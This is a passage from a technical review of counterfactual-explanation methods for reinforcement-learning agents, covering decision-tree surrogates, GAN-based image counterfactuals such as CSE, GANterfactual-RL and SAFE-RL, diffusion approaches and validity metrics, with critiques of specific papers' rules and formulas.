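A decision tree is a set of nested yes-or-no tests. Each internal node compares one feature with a threshold, and each leaf, where a path ends, specifies an action. Every path from the top to a leaf is therefore an if-then rule.

To get such rules, Samadi and colleagues generate counterfactuals for one agent and convert each changed scene into the times-to-collision with the cars on the left, ahead and on the right. They pair these times with the action in the changed scene and fit a decision tree to the pairs.

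The usual fitting program tries many thresholds on every feature and keeps the one that separates the actions best. A common measure of how mixed a group is, the Gini impurity, is

$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of action $k$ in the group. Five "Left" and five "Right" give 0.5. If a threshold splits them into one group with four "Left" and one "Right" and another with the reverse, each group has an impurity of 0.32. A perfect split would bring both to zero. The program then splits each group again in the same way.

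The two versions of the paper print different rules for changing lane. The numbers are presumably seconds.

| Action and version | Left | Ahead | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right", first version | below 7.34 | below 5.96 | above 9.64 |
| "Right", third version | below 7.34 | below 5.96 | below 9.64 |
| "Left", first version | above 10.48 | below 4.23 | below 3.5 |
| "Left", third version | below 10.48 | below 4.23 | below 3.5 |

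In the first version, the agent drives sensibly. It moves right when cars block the left lane and the way ahead but the right lane is free, and it moves left in the mirror-image case. In the third version, the agent moves right when the right lane is blocked too.

The first version is also preferable on logical grounds, because a tree sends every input to exactly one leaf, so two of its rules can never apply to the same scene. When the times-to-collision are 5 seconds on the left, 4 ahead and 3 on the right, both of the third version's rules apply and prescribe opposite lane changes, so no single tree could have produced them. The later inequalities are almost certainly misprints.

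It is less clear which agent these rules belong to. The text of both the first and third versions attributes them to the PPO agent, but the caption in the first version attributes them to the DQN agent.

The first version also has a rule for "Idle", which requires a time-to-collision ahead above 19.11 seconds, and a rule for "Faster", which requires it to be above 25.12. Their other conditions are identical, so both rules apply at 30 seconds. Presumably the tree gave "Idle" between the two values and "Faster" above them, and somebody shortened the rules for print. There is no rule for "Slower", which a safety engineer would probably look for first.

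### Do boundary cases describe a policy better than ordinary driving?

In *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021) had already extracted rules from an agent that plays a Super Mario game, using recorded play instead of counterfactuals. Samadi and colleagues object that an agent in a complex environment may rarely come near its decision boundaries, so rules from its recordings won't show where the boundaries are. Counterfactuals are constructed to lie close to those boundaries.

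The objection is valid but limited. Suppose an agent would change lane whenever the time-to-collision ahead drops below 7 seconds. Its recordings contain many values above 20, where it accelerates, and a few below 3, where another car cut in, but none in between. A typical tree-fitting program puts the threshold midway, at 11.5 seconds. Counterfactual searches would add cases just below 7, and also just above 7 if some searches start from scenes where the agent changes lane. The tree's threshold would then be very close to 7. But the searches must stop soon after the action changes, and PDCF's searches can overshoot.

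A dataset of counterfactuals misrepresents how often situations occur, because the experimenter decides how many counterfactuals to generate for each action. With equal numbers for each of the five actions, "Slower" makes up a fifth of the data, even if the agent brakes once in a hundred steps. This matters wherever the tree can't separate two actions, because a leaf predicts the most common action among its cases. In a region where the agent accelerates 95% of the time, most of the counterfactuals might be for "Slower", and the tree would then wrongly predict braking.

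Samadi and colleagues report no accuracy for their tree, so readers can't tell how well its rules describe the agent. The authors could easily measure its fidelity to the agent on recorded driving not used to fit the tree. Measuring it again on new counterfactuals would show whether the tree's thresholds are in the right place.

Coppens and colleagues did test their rules by using them to play the game. Their method mines an initial set of rules, then refines it based on how well the rules perform in play, because some wrong actions are far worse than others.

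They also deal with ties between actions. In a 20-by-20 grid where the agent has to reach the top right corner, moving up and moving right are equally good in most squares. If the training data lists one of the two at random, a rule that says "right" for a block of such squares looks wrong half the time, and the program adds further rules to reproduce the noise. Coppens and colleagues instead list every good action for each square and score a rule by

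$$\frac{\hat{E}}{E}\left(\frac{\hat{P}}{\hat{E}} - \frac{P}{E}\right).$$

Here $E$ is the number of examples and $P$ the number for which the rule's action is among the good ones, while $\hat{E}$ and $\hat{P}$ are the same counts for the examples the rule covers. The first factor is higher for rules that cover more examples, and the second is higher for rules that are correct more often than average. The rule "right" now counts as correct throughout the block, so fewer rules are enough. A driving agent at top speed has a similar tie between "Faster" and "Idle", and PDCF's tree cannot ignore it.

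### Reading counterfactuals off a tree

It is possible to work in the opposite direction, by distilling the teacher into a tree first and then reading counterfactuals from its leaves. In an ordinary tree, each leaf covers a box, with a lower limit $l_k$ and an upper limit $u_k$ for every feature $k$ (either may be infinite). The nearest point of the box to a state $x$ is

$$x'_k = \min\left(\max(x_k, l_k),\, u_k\right),$$

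which leaves a feature alone if it is already within its limits and otherwise moves it just far enough.

For example, a scene might have times-to-collision of 6 seconds on the left, 8 ahead and 12 on the right. Under the first version's rules, reaching the leaf for "Right" takes only one change, shortening the time ahead by just over 2.04 seconds. Reaching the leaf for "Left" takes three changes, of 4.48, 3.77 and 8.5 seconds. A program that calculates the smallest change needed to reach each leaf with the target action, then keeps the closest result, finds the tree's nearest counterfactual. It can't get stuck in a local minimum and has no $\lambda$ to tune. It also changes only the features that need to change, which PDCF's Euclidean search doesn't do.

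Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, used the same geometry, but their goal was controllers that a program could prove safe. They measured how far a state can change before the tree's action can change, which is the distance to the nearest counterfactual.

Their algorithm, VIPER, is a version of DAgger in which the teacher plays only the first round and the latest tree plays the later ones. Before fitting each tree, VIPER resamples the collected states in proportion to what is at stake in them,

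$$\tilde\ell(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a),$$

where $V(s)$ is the return the teacher expects from state $s$ and $Q(s,a)$ is what it expects after taking action $a$ there. On an open road, the Q-values might be 10.0, 9.9 and 9.8, so the stake is 0.2. Close behind a slow lorry they might be 10, 9 and 2, which makes the stake 8, and VIPER would draw that state 40 times as often.

A constructed example shows why the weighting is used. In a corridor, the teacher walks left and turns down at one particular square to collect a reward of 30. A policy that always goes left agrees with the teacher on 29 of 30 steps but misses the turn and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right agrees on only one step but earns more than 29 from another reward at that end. Going right is much the better imitation for someone who wants a good controller, but it would be useless as an explanation of the teacher.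 The weighting also puts little emphasis on low-stakes choices such as "Faster" against "Idle", so counterfactuals about those choices will be less reliable.

For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues used the arrangement that PDCF adopted five years later. The teacher was a DQN agent that took images as input, while the tree took the position and velocity of the ball and the motion of the paddle. Their tree had 769 nodes and won every point, averaged over 50 games. Without the weighting, a tree needed 7,967 nodes to do as well. The smaller tree has 385 leaves, so an exact search has at most 385 boxes to check. Computing the distance from a state to the nearest input that changes the tree's action took under 3 seconds. For a neural network with the same kind of input, an exact verification tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

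This exactness applies only to the tree, and the teacher may behave differently. Bastani and colleagues also trained a 31-node tree on a simpler version of Pong, and it too played perfectly in 50 test games. They then used a proof program to find a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and can miss the ball. The original network didn't have this fault. Bastani and colleagues meant to use the tree in place of the network, so finding the fault was a success, and they repaired it by adding one node. But an engineer using the tree to explain the network would have wrongly concluded that the network had the same fault. Counterfactuals from a tree therefore need the same final test on the teacher as PDCF's counterfactuals do.

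### A tree for docking a ship

Gjærum and Strümke include that test in their method for linear model trees, which have a formula in each leaf. One of their agents docks a ship. It receives eight numbers describing the ship's position and velocity in the harbour, and it sets the force of three thrusters and the angle of two of them. Their tree for this agent has 312 leaves.

To explain a decision, the program finds the leaf that contains the current state and orders the other leaves by how close they are in the tree. Within each leaf it looks for a state that is near the original but gives clearly different thruster settings. Then it feeds that state to the original network and reports the network's action, not the tree's. (The printed objective rewards changing many features, although the text asks for few, so one of its signs is probably wrong.)

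Unlike PDCF, which discards candidates when teacher and student disagree, this method always gives the user a true statement about the network, but that statement may not answer the user's question. For example, a user who asks why the ship didn't reverse might get a state in which the tree would reverse but the network only slows down. The method is fast, averaging 0.036 seconds per explanation.

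Ordering leaves by their place in the tree is a weak point. Gjærum and Strümke assume that similar regions are close together in the tree, but they may not be. If the top node tests whether the ship is more than 10 metres from the quay, the states at 9.9 and 10.1 metres are almost identical, yet their leaves are on opposite sides of the tree. A search starting from one will reach the other only after trying every leaf on its own side. With a few hundred leaves, checking all of them would remove the need for the assumption, though it would take longer.

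Remman and Lekkas warn of physically impossible states, and these occur in the counterfactuals for Gjærum and Strümke's second agent, which balances a pendulum and receives the coordinates of the pendulum's free end. If the rod is 1 metre long and its end is at (0.6, 0.8), the only other possible position at the same height is (−0.6, 0.8), so any other counterfactual that changes only the first coordinate would require a rod of a different length. Gjærum and Strümke solved this by replacing the two coordinates with the rod's angle, but they expect a similar fix to be much harder for the ship.

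*Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (2022) points to a more worrying limit. When started from the same positions, the tree and the network often steered alike, even in runs where only the network docked. They differed most when the network failed, and those are the runs an engineer most wants explained.

### Soft trees

An ordinary decision tree suits images poorly because a test on a single pixel means little. Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) instead distilled a Mario agent into a soft decision tree. Each node multiplies all the inputs by learned weights, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of taking the right-hand branch. A sum of 0.4, for instance, gives a probability of about 0.6. A node's weights form an image the size of the input that shows which parts of the screen influence that branch.

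*Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) criticises the resulting heatmaps for explaining only a single moment, for example that Mario jumped at one point because certain pixels were the reddest. Soft trees are no better for reading off counterfactuals. Every leaf contributes to every decision, so there are no boxes to search, and a gradient search over the pixels would produce the invisible noise again.

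A soft tree can be converted into a hard one after training. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) does this for agents that plan bridge maintenance, and recommends training with a low temperature so that the conversion reduces performance only slightly. At a temperature of 0.1, the sum of 0.4 gives a probability of 0.98, so rounding it to 1 changes little. The hard tree's tests still combine several features, so its regions have slanted sides and finding the nearest point requires an optimisation program.

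### How large a tree has to be

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled ten agents into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. The table shows five of them.

| Task | Network's return | Tree's return | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 500 | 488 | 98% |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 | 100% |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 | 156% |
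| HalfCheetah (running) | 8,898 | 5,023 | 56% |
| Walker2d (walking) | 3,917 | 1,815 | 46% |

Ringer and Tokic used the distillation method of *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which claims that compact trees match the networks they are distilled from across a diverse set of tasks. That seems right for simple tasks. Ringer and Tokic blame the limit on the number of leaves for the losses in running and walking. The VIPER results are consistent with this, since a tree of 9,757 nodes kept 96% of its teacher's return in HalfCheetah, though that teacher was different from theirs.

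Size matters more for a summary than for a surrogate. People won't read 1,024 rules, but a program can quickly search the boxes they define and show the user a single counterfactual.

Ringer and Tokic prune their trees to make them readable. Their most successful method counts how often the policy visits each node, removes a batch of the least visited ones and measures the return again. If the return has fallen too far, it restores the batch and tries each half separately. For CartPole, this reduced the tree to six leaves without lowering the return. In a version of LunarLander with continuous actions, the return fell from 236.5 with 1,024 leaves to 163.5 with 126, then rose to 206.4 with 32. Returns varied by around 100 or more between episodes, so some of these differences are noise.

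Pruning the least-visited branches suits a controller better than an explanation. A counterfactual often involves a situation the agent rarely meets, such as a car 3 metres ahead at full speed, and the branch for that situation is among the first removed. The pruned tree may earn the same return but give the wrong answer to "what if the car ahead had been that close?"

Training a tree from the start avoids the need for a surrogate. SYMPOL, a method in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), trains trees directly by reinforcement learning, and after pruning they average 50.5 nodes out of a possible 255. *SPOT* (2025) also optimises trees of limited size for return, and describes scaling to larger problems as an open challenge. Because such a tree is itself the policy, its nearest counterfactual is also the agent's. But the tree needs meaningful features as input, so this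 approach doesn't help with an agent that has to drive from images.

The choice of features can matter more than the fitting method. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) computes a policy for a fruit-picking game and finds that a standard program needs a decision tree with 15 layers to represent it. One cause is that the available tests don't include whether a given type of fruit has the most left on its fruit tree. The other is that the policy chooses arbitrarily between equally good actions. Adding the missing test and letting the program choose among policies that meet the same goal produced, within a minute, a small decision tree that picks whichever type of fruit has the most left.

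Time-to-collision serves the same purpose in PDCF's rules and is probably the main reason they are so short. The second half of the remedy, using a simpler policy that performs as well, doesn't help explain an existing agent, because the simpler policy is a different one. If the agent's choices between near-equal actions are arbitrary, a faithful tree has to reproduce them.

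## Methods that generate counterfactual images directly

PDCF and the tree surrogates need someone to supply meaningful features, such as the positions of cars. Three other methods work from images alone and use no student model. Each trains a network to redraw the agent's input so that the agent chooses a different action.

All three methods build on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Training the two against each other makes the generator's images more realistic. Only the generator is used after training.

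### Taking the action out of the picture

*Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Neal and colleagues, 2019) introduced counterfactual states for agents that play Atari games. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) describes the method, which later papers call CSE, in more detail. CSE adapts a technique for recolouring pictures of flowers, in which one network compresses a picture but leaves out the flower's colour, so that a second network can redraw the same flower in any colour. In CSE, the first network leaves out the agent's action instead of the colour.

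An encoder $E$ compresses the current game image $s$ into 16 numbers. The generator $G$ receives these numbers together with the agent's action probabilities $\pi(s)$, and learns to rebuild the image by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{AE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} \left\| G\left(E(s), \pi(s)\right) - s \right\|_2^2.$$

After training, a program can combine the old 16 numbers with new probabilities and see what the generator draws. With this loss alone, Olson and colleagues found that the generator ignored the probabilities, because the 16 numbers already held everything it needed. They therefore added a discriminator that tries to predict the action probabilities from the 16 numbers. The encoder trains to make that prediction as uncertain as possible, which means maximising its entropy,

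$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

With six actions, the entropy is 0 when the discriminator gives one action a probability of 1, and about 1.79 when it gives all six the same probability. Once the encoder has removed the information about the action, the generator has to use the action probabilities to rebuild the image.

A weight $\lambda$ sets how much the entropy counts. Too high a value makes the images unrealistic, and too low a value means they barely change when the probabilities change. Olson and colleagues set it to 20 in the first paper and to 50 for most agents in the second. Because this discriminator receives only the 16 numbers, no part of the training directly penalises an image for looking fake.

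Small objects caused another problem, because a bullet covers only a few pixels and thousands of background pixels outweigh it in the training error. Olson and colleagues ignore errors of up to 2 on the 0 to 255 colour scale, so that once the background is nearly right, training focuses on objects such as bullets.

### Searching inside the agent

The generator also needs suitable new probabilities. Giving the target action a probability of 1 might produce odd images, since the agent seldom outputs anything like that. CSE instead searches the agent's latent space, the 256 numbers $z$ that its second-to-last layer passes to the action outputs. Many combinations of 256 numbers correspond to no game image at all. A Wasserstein autoencoder reduces this risk. It is a pair of networks, $E_w$ and $D_w$, that compress $z$ to 128 numbers and restore it, with an extra loss that leaves fewer gaps between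 the compressed points. The search looks for

$$z_w^* = \arg\min_{z_w} \left\| z_w - E_w(z) \right\|_2^2 + \log\left(1 - \pi(D_w(z_w), a')\right),$$

where $\pi(D_w(z_w), a')$ is the probability that the restored numbers give to the target action $a'$. The generator then receives the new probabilities and the original 16 numbers.

CSE's search, like PDCF's, balances closeness against the target action and can overshoot. Raising the target's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the logarithm by 2.3, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.9. The search can therefore keep lowering it long after the target has become the most probable action. CSE adjusts 128 unnamed numbers, whereas PDCF adjusts 24 named ones, such as the speed of a certain car. CSE also measures closeness inside the agent, so a small change may look large on the screen if the agent responds similarly to both images.

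Olson and colleagues tested the autoencoder by having the agent play while its 256 numbers passed through $E_w$ and $D_w$ before reaching the outputs. The agent kept its average score, but as with a student's return, an equal score doesn't establish that it made the same decisions.

A more serious weakness is that CSE's training does not require the agent to choose the target action when it receives the generated image. The search finds internal values that produce the target action, and a separate network then draws the image from them. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, give this weakness as one reason why only 17% to 28% of CSE's images produced the target action in their tests on two Atari games.

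The generator also learns which images tend to accompany which actions, whether or not the image caused the action. In Crazy Climber, a game about scaling a building, one counterfactual for moving up shows the climber's legs in position for a vertical move. This position may just reflect the agent's previous action, since an agent that has started climbing usually keeps climbing. When Samadi and colleagues tested CSE on Pong, one counterfactual changed the score from 7–0 to 7–1.

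Some of CSE's images suggest a sensible reason for the agent's action. In one from Seaquest, a submarine game, an enemy has to appear on the left before the agent turns around and fires. But another Seaquest image contains two of the player's submarines, which never happens in the training data.

Samadi and colleagues write in both their papers that users of CSE can't specify the target action. This seems to be wrong, because the search formula takes $a'$ as an input. They may have been thinking of the study with human participants, where a program picked the action that required the largest change in the 128 numbers.

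### Translating between groups of states

GANterfactual-RL treats the task as image translation. Translation networks can turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra while leaving the field behind it alone. Huber and colleagues sort recorded states into groups by the action the agent chose,

$$A_i = \{s \in S \mid \pi(s) = a_i\},$$

and train a network to translate a state from one group to another. They use StarGAN, a design in which one generator receives an image and the target group. With five actions, a separate network for every ordered pair would mean training 20 of them.

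The generator minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \mathcal{L}_{cls} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{rec}.$$

- The adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ is lower when the discriminator takes the generated image for a real one.
- The action-classification loss is $\mathcal{L}_{cls} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log D_{cls}(a' \mid G(s,a'))\right]$. Here $D_{cls}$ is a second output of the discriminator, which learns from real images to predict the agent's action.
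- The reconstruction loss is $\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \mathbb{E}\left[\| s - G(G(s,a'),a) \|_1\right]$. It compares the original image with the result of translating it to the target action and back again.

In one example, Pac-Man doesn't take the shortest route to a pill. In the counterfactual, the ghost is gone and the agent takes that route, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost. The reconstruction loss makes such deletions difficult, because the return translation has to put the ghost back in the right place from an image that doesn't contain it. The generator can reduce this loss by avoiding deletions or by leaving faint traces that mark where the object was.

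The generator is trained using $D_{cls}$ in place of the agent. $D_{cls}$ is trained on the agent's chosen actions with the same kind of loss as PDCF's negative log-likelihood, so it is effectively a student that takes images as input instead of object lists. A counterfactual fails if it changes this student's prediction but not the agent's action.

$D_{cls}$ also lacks information that the agent has. The agent receives four grey images, but Huber and colleagues save only the latest one, in colour, so that the counterfactuals look like the game as people see it. A single image doesn't show which way a ghost is moving, just as the input to PDCF's Pong student doesn't show whether the ball is rising or falling.

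The test for a counterfactual feeds the agent a stack of four copies of the generated image, which removes all motion from the input. The lack of motion might change the agent's action even if the generator changed nothing. A useful control would feed the agent four copies of the original image and count how often it already picks the target action.

Samadi and colleagues object that the repetition risks misleading labels, especially when training the discriminator. But Huber and colleagues report that the labels come from real play with the full stack of frames, so the labels are correct, though the discriminator can't see the motion that some of them depend on.

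### Cleaning the training data

Agents tend to repeat themselves, so recordings of their play make poor training data for a generator. Huber and colleagues have the agent take 20% of its actions at random so that it reaches more varied states, but exclude the states in which it acted randomly from the data. They then remove duplicates and discard examples of common actions until all actions appear equally often.

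Each agent's Pac-Man dataset began with 400,000 states. Of these, 230,450 remained for the agent that hunts blue ghosts, 277,045 for the one that collects power pills, and only 40,580 for the one that earns its reward by staying alive. The last agent survives about nine times as long as the others, so it probably revisits the same states.

Huber and colleagues measured the effect of the cleaning on the blue-ghost agent. When the generator was trained without it, validity fell from 0.59 to 0.45, and the share of pixel values left unchanged fell from 0.73 to 0.50. They tested both generators on states from the cleaned data, which favours the one trained on similarly balanced states. They also tested the cleaning steps only together, so it is unclear which step mattered. For Space Invaders, they skipped the balancing and most of the duplicate removal to stay comparable with CSE. Validity for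 the normal agent was 0.70, higher than for any of the Pac-Man agents.

Realistic training data doesn't guarantee realistic images. Saulières presents counterfactual images for a Ms Pac-Man agent that moves right, intended to show when it would move left instead. Ms Pac-Man is missing from one image and only partly visible in another.

### Steering the generator with a saliency map

SAFE-RL, by the researchers who developed PDCF, uses a saliency map $m$ to guide where the generator makes changes. Eigen-CAM computes this map from the agent's convolutional layers, giving every pixel a value between 0 and 1. The generator takes the map, the last four grey images, the latest image in colour and the target action as input. It returns changed versions of the images and a prediction $m'$ of the saliency map that the changed images would have.

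Generating all four images allows the cars to move, but it makes the problem much larger. In the roundabout task, each image is 448 by 448 pixels (PDCF's printed parameter count implies the same size), so the grey images alone contain about 800,000 numbers, which have to be consistent with one another. CSE did not converge on the roundabout task.

The generator doesn't redraw everything from scratch. It produces new content and an attention mask, and then mixes the content with the original according to the mask. Where the mask is 0, the original pixel stays. Samadi and colleagues keep the adversarial and reconstruction losses from GANterfactual-RL and change or add three others:

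$$\mathcal{L}_{cls} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi(a' \mid s')\right],$$
$$\mathcal{L}_{fuse} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\| (s - s') \odot (1 - m) \right\|_1\right],$$
$$\mathcal{L}_{pred} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\| m' - M(s') \right\|_1\right].$$

Here $s'$ is the generated stack, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $M(s')$ is the map that Eigen-CAM computes for the generated stack. Reconstruction has a weight of 10 and every other loss a weight of 1. (The printed total omits the reconstruction loss and puts the wrong sign before the adversarial one. Taken literally, it would reward images that look fake.)

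SAFE-RL's classification loss uses the agent where GANterfactual-RL uses a stand-in for it, so the generator learns from the agent's actual response. Gradients must pass through the agent's network during training, so SAFE-RL would need the agent's weights even if someone else supplied the saliency maps.

The fuse loss penalises changes more heavily where saliency is low. Changing a pixel by 100 grey levels gives a penalty of 10 where the saliency is 0.9, and 90 where it is 0.1. This suits changes to cars that already influence the agent, but it discourages adding cars to an empty stretch of road. Saliency measures what matters in the present scene, so it can be close to zero at a spot where a counterfactual may require a new object, such as a lorry that could change the agent's decision.

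The prediction loss corrects a fault in an earlier version made for image classifiers, whose generator simply copied its input map to the output.

Olson and colleagues cite work showing that saliency maps can lead people to wrong conclusions about an agent. SAFE-RL uses the maps only to guide the generator, then tests the resulting image on the agent. A misleading map could make the generator miss a better counterfactual, but it couldn't make an invalid one pass the test.

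Samadi and colleagues illustrate the output with a DQN agent on the highway that picks "Faster". To change the action to "Left", SAFE-RL blocks the lanes ahead and to the right, and for "Right" it does the reverse. For "Slower", it surrounds the car. They conclude that the policy is rational. For "Idle", the generator blocks the right lane, although they note that the car is already at top speed and that the agent rates "Idle" and "Faster" equally. Given this tie, almost any slight alteration could change the decision, so the blocked lane may be irrelevant.

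### What the added losses contribute

Samadi and colleagues trained SAFE-RL for the DQN highway agent with and without the fuse and prediction losses.

| Added losses | Validity | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 77.43% | 78.23% |
| Prediction only | 94.51% | 77.05% |
| Fuse only | 81.35% | 55.47% |
| Both | 100% | 57.90% |

The prediction loss accounts for most of the rise in validity, adding 17 to 19 percentage points, and the fuse loss accounts for most of the drop in changed pixels. It isn't obvious why predicting a saliency map should make the agent switch more often, but Samadi and colleagues suggest that it teaches the generator how the agent distributes its attention. The results come from one agent in one task.

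Without either loss, SAFE-RL does about as well as GANterfactual-RL, which reached 73.88% for the same agent. This is surprising because that version of SAFE-RL presumably still generates four images and trains against the agent itself. Both features address clear faults in GANterfactual-RL, but together they seem to have added less than four percentage points.

Even the full version changes 58% of the pixels, far more than a few added cars would cover. The attention mask may be responsible, since a mask value of 0.01 shifts a pixel by one grey level where the new content differs from the original by 100 levels. Such shifts are invisible but could affect the agent, because a generator that follows gradients through the agent's network can change the action in the same way as an adversarial attack. The discriminator should suppress some of this noise because real images contain none, but small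 traces may remain.

The perfect validity score could therefore come partly from noise rather than from the cars that a user sees. Restoring every pixel that changed too little to see, then running the agent again, would test this. Samadi and colleagues do not report such a test. GANterfactual-RL has less of this risk because its generator trains against $D_{cls}$, so any noise it learned would change the output of $D_{cls}$ but might not affect the agent.

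### What each method requires

The table sets the three methods beside PDCF.

| | PDCF | CSE | GANterfactual-RL | SAFE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the simulator | Images, object lists, redrawn scenes | Images | Images | Images |
| From the agent | Scores or probabilities for all actions | Action probabilities, output of the second-to-last layer, weights of the last layer | Chosen actions | Weights |
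| Training data | Recorded play with object lists | 25 million steps of play | About 40,000 to 380,000 states | Recorded play with saliency maps |
| Target action | User can choose | User can choose | User can choose | User can choose |
| Images for the agent | Four, drawn by the simulator | One | One, repeated four times | Four |
| Work per explanation | Gradient search | Gradient search | One pass through the generator | One pass through the generator |

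CSE may need less data than the table suggests, since Olson and colleagues found that a tenth of it was enough for meaningful results.

GANterfactual-RL has the fewest requirements. An outside inspector could train it on recordings of an agent's play, without the agent's weights or a simulator, but would still have to run the agent on the counterfactuals to check them. SAFE-RL needs the agent's weights, so a manufacturer could use it on its own agents. PDCF doesn't need the weights, but it does need a simulator, so it can't be used on recordings from a real road.

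In return, PDCF describes its changes in words, for example that the car ahead is 15 metres closer, while the other methods return an image and leave the user to spot the difference. Olson and colleagues add coloured highlights for this reason, but even these are hard to read in Crazy Climber, because the climber stays at the same height on the screen while the whole building moves. Image generators also make mistakes. When Samadi and colleagues tested GANterfactual-RL on the highway, it moved a car off the road, and on the roundabout it faded out cars that had no bearing on the decision.

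The methods also differ in what they count as a small change. PDCF measures it in the object list, CSE in the agent's latent space, and SAFE-RL mainly in the pixels outside the salient regions. GANterfactual-RL has no direct measure and relies on the return translation. Bekkemoen and Langseth (2025) write in *Outcome-Based Semifactuals for Reinforcement Learning* that the problems counterfactual methods for agents still have to solve include defining similar states and avoiding states unlike those the agent normally encounters.

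### Diffusion models

For image classifiers, much of the recent work on counterfactuals has moved from GANs to diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. During training, a program mixes a clean image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon,$$

and a network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict the noise. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ rises and the image disappears.

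*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the usual way to make a counterfactual. A program adds noise to the original image up to some intermediate step, which erases the details but leaves the overall layout. It then removes the noise gradually and shifts each prediction by the classifier's gradient,

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) - \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\; \nabla_{x_t} \log p(y' \mid x_t),$$

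so that the restored details favour the target class $y'$.

An ordinary classifier is not trained on noisy images, so its gradient on $x_t$ may be unreliable. One remedy is to estimate the clean image first. For example, with $\bar\alpha_t = 0.36$, a pixel of 0.5 and noise of 1 give $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.1$. If the network predicts noise of 0.9, the estimate is $(1.1 - 0.72)/0.6 \approx 0.63$, which is rough but takes only one step. According to *FiRe* (2026), FastDiME uses this one-step estimate to speed up DiME, which first brought this kind of guidance to counterfactuals. ACE starts from an adversarial example and uses a diffusion model to turn the noise into meaningful changes.

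Two newer methods restrict changes to part of the image, much as SAFE-RL does. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses a visual explanation of the classifier to find the region to edit. In *MaskDiME*, Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) adjust the region during editing, and report that their method runs over 30 times faster than their baseline without extra training.

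In principle, an agent's $\log \pi(a' \mid s)$ could replace the classifier's $\log p(y' \mid x_t)$. This would require the agent's weights, as in SAFE-RL, and the four images would have to change together. Small objects would also be difficult, since enough noise to let a car change lanes would erase a ball the size of Pong's. Samadi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers had hardly explored diffusion counterfactuals for agents. In August 2026, GANterfactual-RL was still the only image-translation method in the library of *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*.

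Diffusion has also been used with agents for purposes other than explanation. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to attack an agent by altering the images it receives. *Look Back* (2026) generates counterfactuals to train agents, but these change the action and keep the recorded chance events the same.

A simpler approach tests a stated reason instead of searching for the smallest change. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) applies it to driving models that write out their reasoning before they plan a path. If the reasoning names an object as relevant, the researchers remove that object from the camera images, run the model again and measure how far the planned path moves. They compare this with the effect of blanking the cameras,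 which shows how strongly the model responds to its images at all. The test covers only objects the model names, so it would miss a car that influenced the path but wasn't mentioned.

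## Measured results in simulated driving and Atari games

Samadi and colleagues compared PDCF with CSE and GANterfactual-RL in October 2023, and SAFE-RL with the same two methods on the same tasks in 2024. Nearly all the published scores that can be used to compare these four methods therefore come from one research group. The scores support PDCF's main advantage, that it changes little of the picture, but they are less reliable than their two decimal places suggest.

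### Three tasks and nine agents

In the highway task, the agent drives a green car among blue ones on a multi-lane road. As described earlier, it has five actions and a reward that favours speed and penalises crashes. The roundabout task has the same actions and form of reward. The car follows a planned route through flowing traffic, so the agent decides only when to change lane and how fast to drive.

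In Pong, the agent moves the right-hand paddle against the game's built-in opponent. Its actions are "Up", "Down" and "NOOP", which leaves the paddle where it is. It gains a point when the ball passes the opponent and loses one when the ball passes its own paddle. A game ends when one side has 21 points, so the return lies between −21 and 21.

Samadi and colleagues trained a DQN, an A2C and a PPO agent for each of three tasks, nine agents in total. The tests of SAFE-RL add two games, Space Invaders and Ms Pac-Man, and so cover fifteen agents. PDCF has no results for these two games. Its object list would have to include dozens of invaders or pellets, many of which disappear during play.

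### What the scores measure

Validity is the share of proposed counterfactuals that work. Huber and colleagues define it, along with proximity and sparsity, as

$$\text{Validity} = \frac{N_T}{N}, \qquad \text{Proximity} = 1 - \frac{\|s - s'\|_1}{255\,n}, \qquad \text{Sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\|s - s'\|_0}{n}.$$

Here $N_T$ is the number of counterfactuals that make the agent pick the target action, out of $N$ tested. The original image $s$ and the counterfactual $s'$ each consist of $n$ numbers between 0 and 255. $\|s - s'\|_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the changes, and $\|s - s'\|_0$ is how many of the numbers changed. Higher is better for all three scores.

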